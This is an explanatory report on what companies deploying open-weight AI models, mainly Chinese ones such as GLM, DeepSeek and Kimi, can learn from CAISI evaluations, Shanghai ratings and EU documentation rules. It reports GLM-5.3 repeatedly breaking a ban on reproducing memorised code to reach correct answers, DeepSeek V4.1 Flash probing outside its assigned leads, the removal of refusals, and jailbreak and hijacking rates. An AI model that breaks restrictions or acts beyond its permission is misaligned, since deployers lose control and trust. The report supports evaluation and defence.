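A company that downloads an open-weight model controls when it changes versions, so it avoids unannounced updates. But it also loses the developer's filters and monitoring, and people can remove the model's trained refusals. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, puts the cost of removing them from one recent Z.ai model at a few thousand dollars of computing. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic weakened the refusals of GLM-5.2's successor while preserving most of its normal abilities. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also warns that users can circumvent the safeguards of any open-weight model they host.

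Customers can't retrain a model that stays on a company's servers. The more immediate danger for a deployer is downloading a version that someone else has altered, or not knowing which model it has. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, Rakuten launched its AI 3.0 as Japan's largest model, but the configuration files showed that it was built on DeepSeek V3. A deployer that doesn't know the base model can't look up its test results, which may not apply to the altered version anyway.

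The developer may also not have published a report. According to CAISI, Z.ai published no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on cyber capability, agent security or safeguards. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all of the newer model's gains to further training on the same base model. That training may have changed how the model handles restrictions, so a company can't assume that GLM-5.3 resists hijacking as well as GLM-5.2 did.

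The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 and forbade it to output code reproduced from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach correct answers, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular advises companies to check how reliably such a model follows restrictions before giving it more access or autonomy.

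A high success rate can hide the same problem in other models. The Israeli firm A Security gave seven models the same 100 leads to investigate in deliberately vulnerable web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, the best result. It also reported findings outside its assigned lead most often, on at least 4.5% of leads, compared with under 2.5% for the others. A security team that chose the model for its success rate might get an agent that probes systems it has no permission to test.

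### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

Deployers of Chinese open-weight models can get some of the missing evidence from CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), though its evaluations don't all cover the same risks.

| Model and date of publication | What CAISI tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Capability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, political bias | Behind US models, and much less secure |
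| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Capability, censorship in four languages | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, with heavy censorship in Chinese |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Capability, cost | About eight months behind the leading US models |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Capability, hijacking, safeguards | Resisted public hijacking attacks but helped to build exploits |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Cyber capability | Behind the best US models, ahead of GLM-5.2 |

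In 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four US models on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights. The results therefore apply to a company that hosts the model itself, but may not apply to DeepSeek's own service.

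The contrast with GLM-5.2 shows why a deployer shouldn't assume that a verdict on one Chinese model applies to another. GLM-5.2 also refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step. Its refusals seem to depend on whether a request sounds malicious.

To compare models across benchmarks, CAISI estimates each model's ability θ and each task's difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

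p = 1 / (1 + e^(-(θ - δ)))

CAISI then converts ability to a points scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. CAISI (2026) gave 800 points to DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1,260 to GPT-5.5, which makes GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task about 13 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

The overall score is a poor guide for a company with one use in mind. On a set of mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, which tests whether models can rewrite software in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78% respectively. A company building a mathematics tutor could reasonably choose V4 Pro, the cheaper model, but a company moving old software to a new language might not.

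*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) states the limits of its tests. Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. But the network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The result shows that the model can attack small, weakly protected networks once it has a way in, but it doesn't show whether the model could get past a company's security team.

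### How far to trust CAISI

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI's V4 Pro results show the gap between US and Chinese models widening, while an index from Artificial Analysis shows it holding fairly steady. The suspicion is understandable, because NIST's announcement of the 2025 results quoted the US Commerce Secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", and the government's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models.

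CAISI's methods provide some protection against bias. For V4 Pro, CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check its setup. It has also published findings that favour Chinese models. V4 Pro was cheaper than the US comparison model on five of seven benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack.

Other testers also find that open-weight models are only months behind on cyber tasks. UK AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, and Barry estimated six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. These estimates don't show whether the overall gap is widening, but that matters more to governments than to a company choosing a model.

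The tests also have practical weaknesses for deployers. Outsiders can't inspect CAISI's private benchmarks. Its GLM-5.2 safeguard tests compare an open model without added filters against US services with their filters on. This comparison is fair for someone choosing between those two setups, but it doesn't show how GLM-5.2 would perform behind a deployer's own filters. The V4 Pro evaluation reported no hijacking tests, although CAISI later included a DeepSeek V4 model as a comparison in its GLM-5.2 security tests.

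Small differences between scores also deserve little weight. CAISI put GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench in its own assessment, with a standard error of 0.9 points, and at 24% in the joint Kimi K3 assessment. That difference is larger than one would expect from the stated error.

### What a yellow rating leaves out

The Shanghai framework calls for stronger safeguards in the yellow zone. A yellow rating gives a deployer good reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to act on because it doesn't show which safeguards to add or who should add them. The developer of a closed model may already have added filters, while anyone deploying an open-weight model has to add the safeguards themselves.

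The same colour can also cover large differences. A model that solved 17 of the 40 CyBench puzzles and one that solved all 40 would need very different controls, but both would be past the yellow line, and there is no numerical red line to separate them.

A zone's importance also depends on the product. Most models in the first Shanghai report were yellow for persuasion, which matters a great deal for a companion app used by lonely teenagers and very little for an agent that pays invoices. A green rating for cyber offence would not show that the invoice agent is safe from hijacking, in which an attacker uses the model against the company that deployed it. That rating concerns how much a model could help an attacker, and none of the seven Shanghai risk areas covers hijacking.

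A rating would be more useful if it included the test conditions, for example "yellow for persuasion in long private conversations, tested without filters". A deployer could then see whether the warning applies to its product and which control to try first.

### What EU rules give downstream firms

Under the EU Code of Practice, developers that sign the transparency chapter must give information to "downstream providers", the firms that build a model into their own AI systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories must publish contact details for requests and normally have 14 days to supply the necessary documentation and any clarifications. They must also keep the documentation up to date. These duties don't apply to free, open-source models unless the models pose systemic risk, so users of smaller open models may not receive this information.

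The Code's standard documentation form covers:

- The model's name, version, release date and licence
- Its architecture, size, and input and output formats
- Intended and approved uses
- The software and hardware it depends on
- How the developer trained it and on what data
- Energy and computing use

Some of these items are for the regulator, so a downstream firm may not receive the whole form. Even with the whole form, the invoice company would get only part of its answer. The form identifies the version and the approved uses, but it has no categories for hijacking rates, broken restrictions or the tools used in safety tests. That evidence would fit better in the Model Report, but a downstream firm sees at most the report's public summary.

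A developer can keep its documentation current without warning customers about changes, so a firm that checks it only once could miss an important one. The firm's contract should require advance notice of new versions, time to test them, and access to the old version in the meantime. A large customer can probably negotiate this, but a small one may have to accept the standard terms and rerun its tests on a schedule.

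### Do deployers use these reports?

Nobody appears to have published a study of how often deployers read system cards or change a decision because of one. There is indirect evidence from the House committees' investigation, which questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, about their use of Chinese models. The committees found that cost, customisation and near-frontier performance were driving adoption. They did not list safety reports, but a political report arguing against Chinese models is weak evidence of how most companies choose. The committees also reviewed internal evaluation records, which suggests that some companies test models themselves.

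NIST describes an agreement under which CAISI will support AI evaluation during procurement by the General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies. Testing during procurement is more useful than reading a report after signing the contract, because the buyer can still ask for changes or choose another model.
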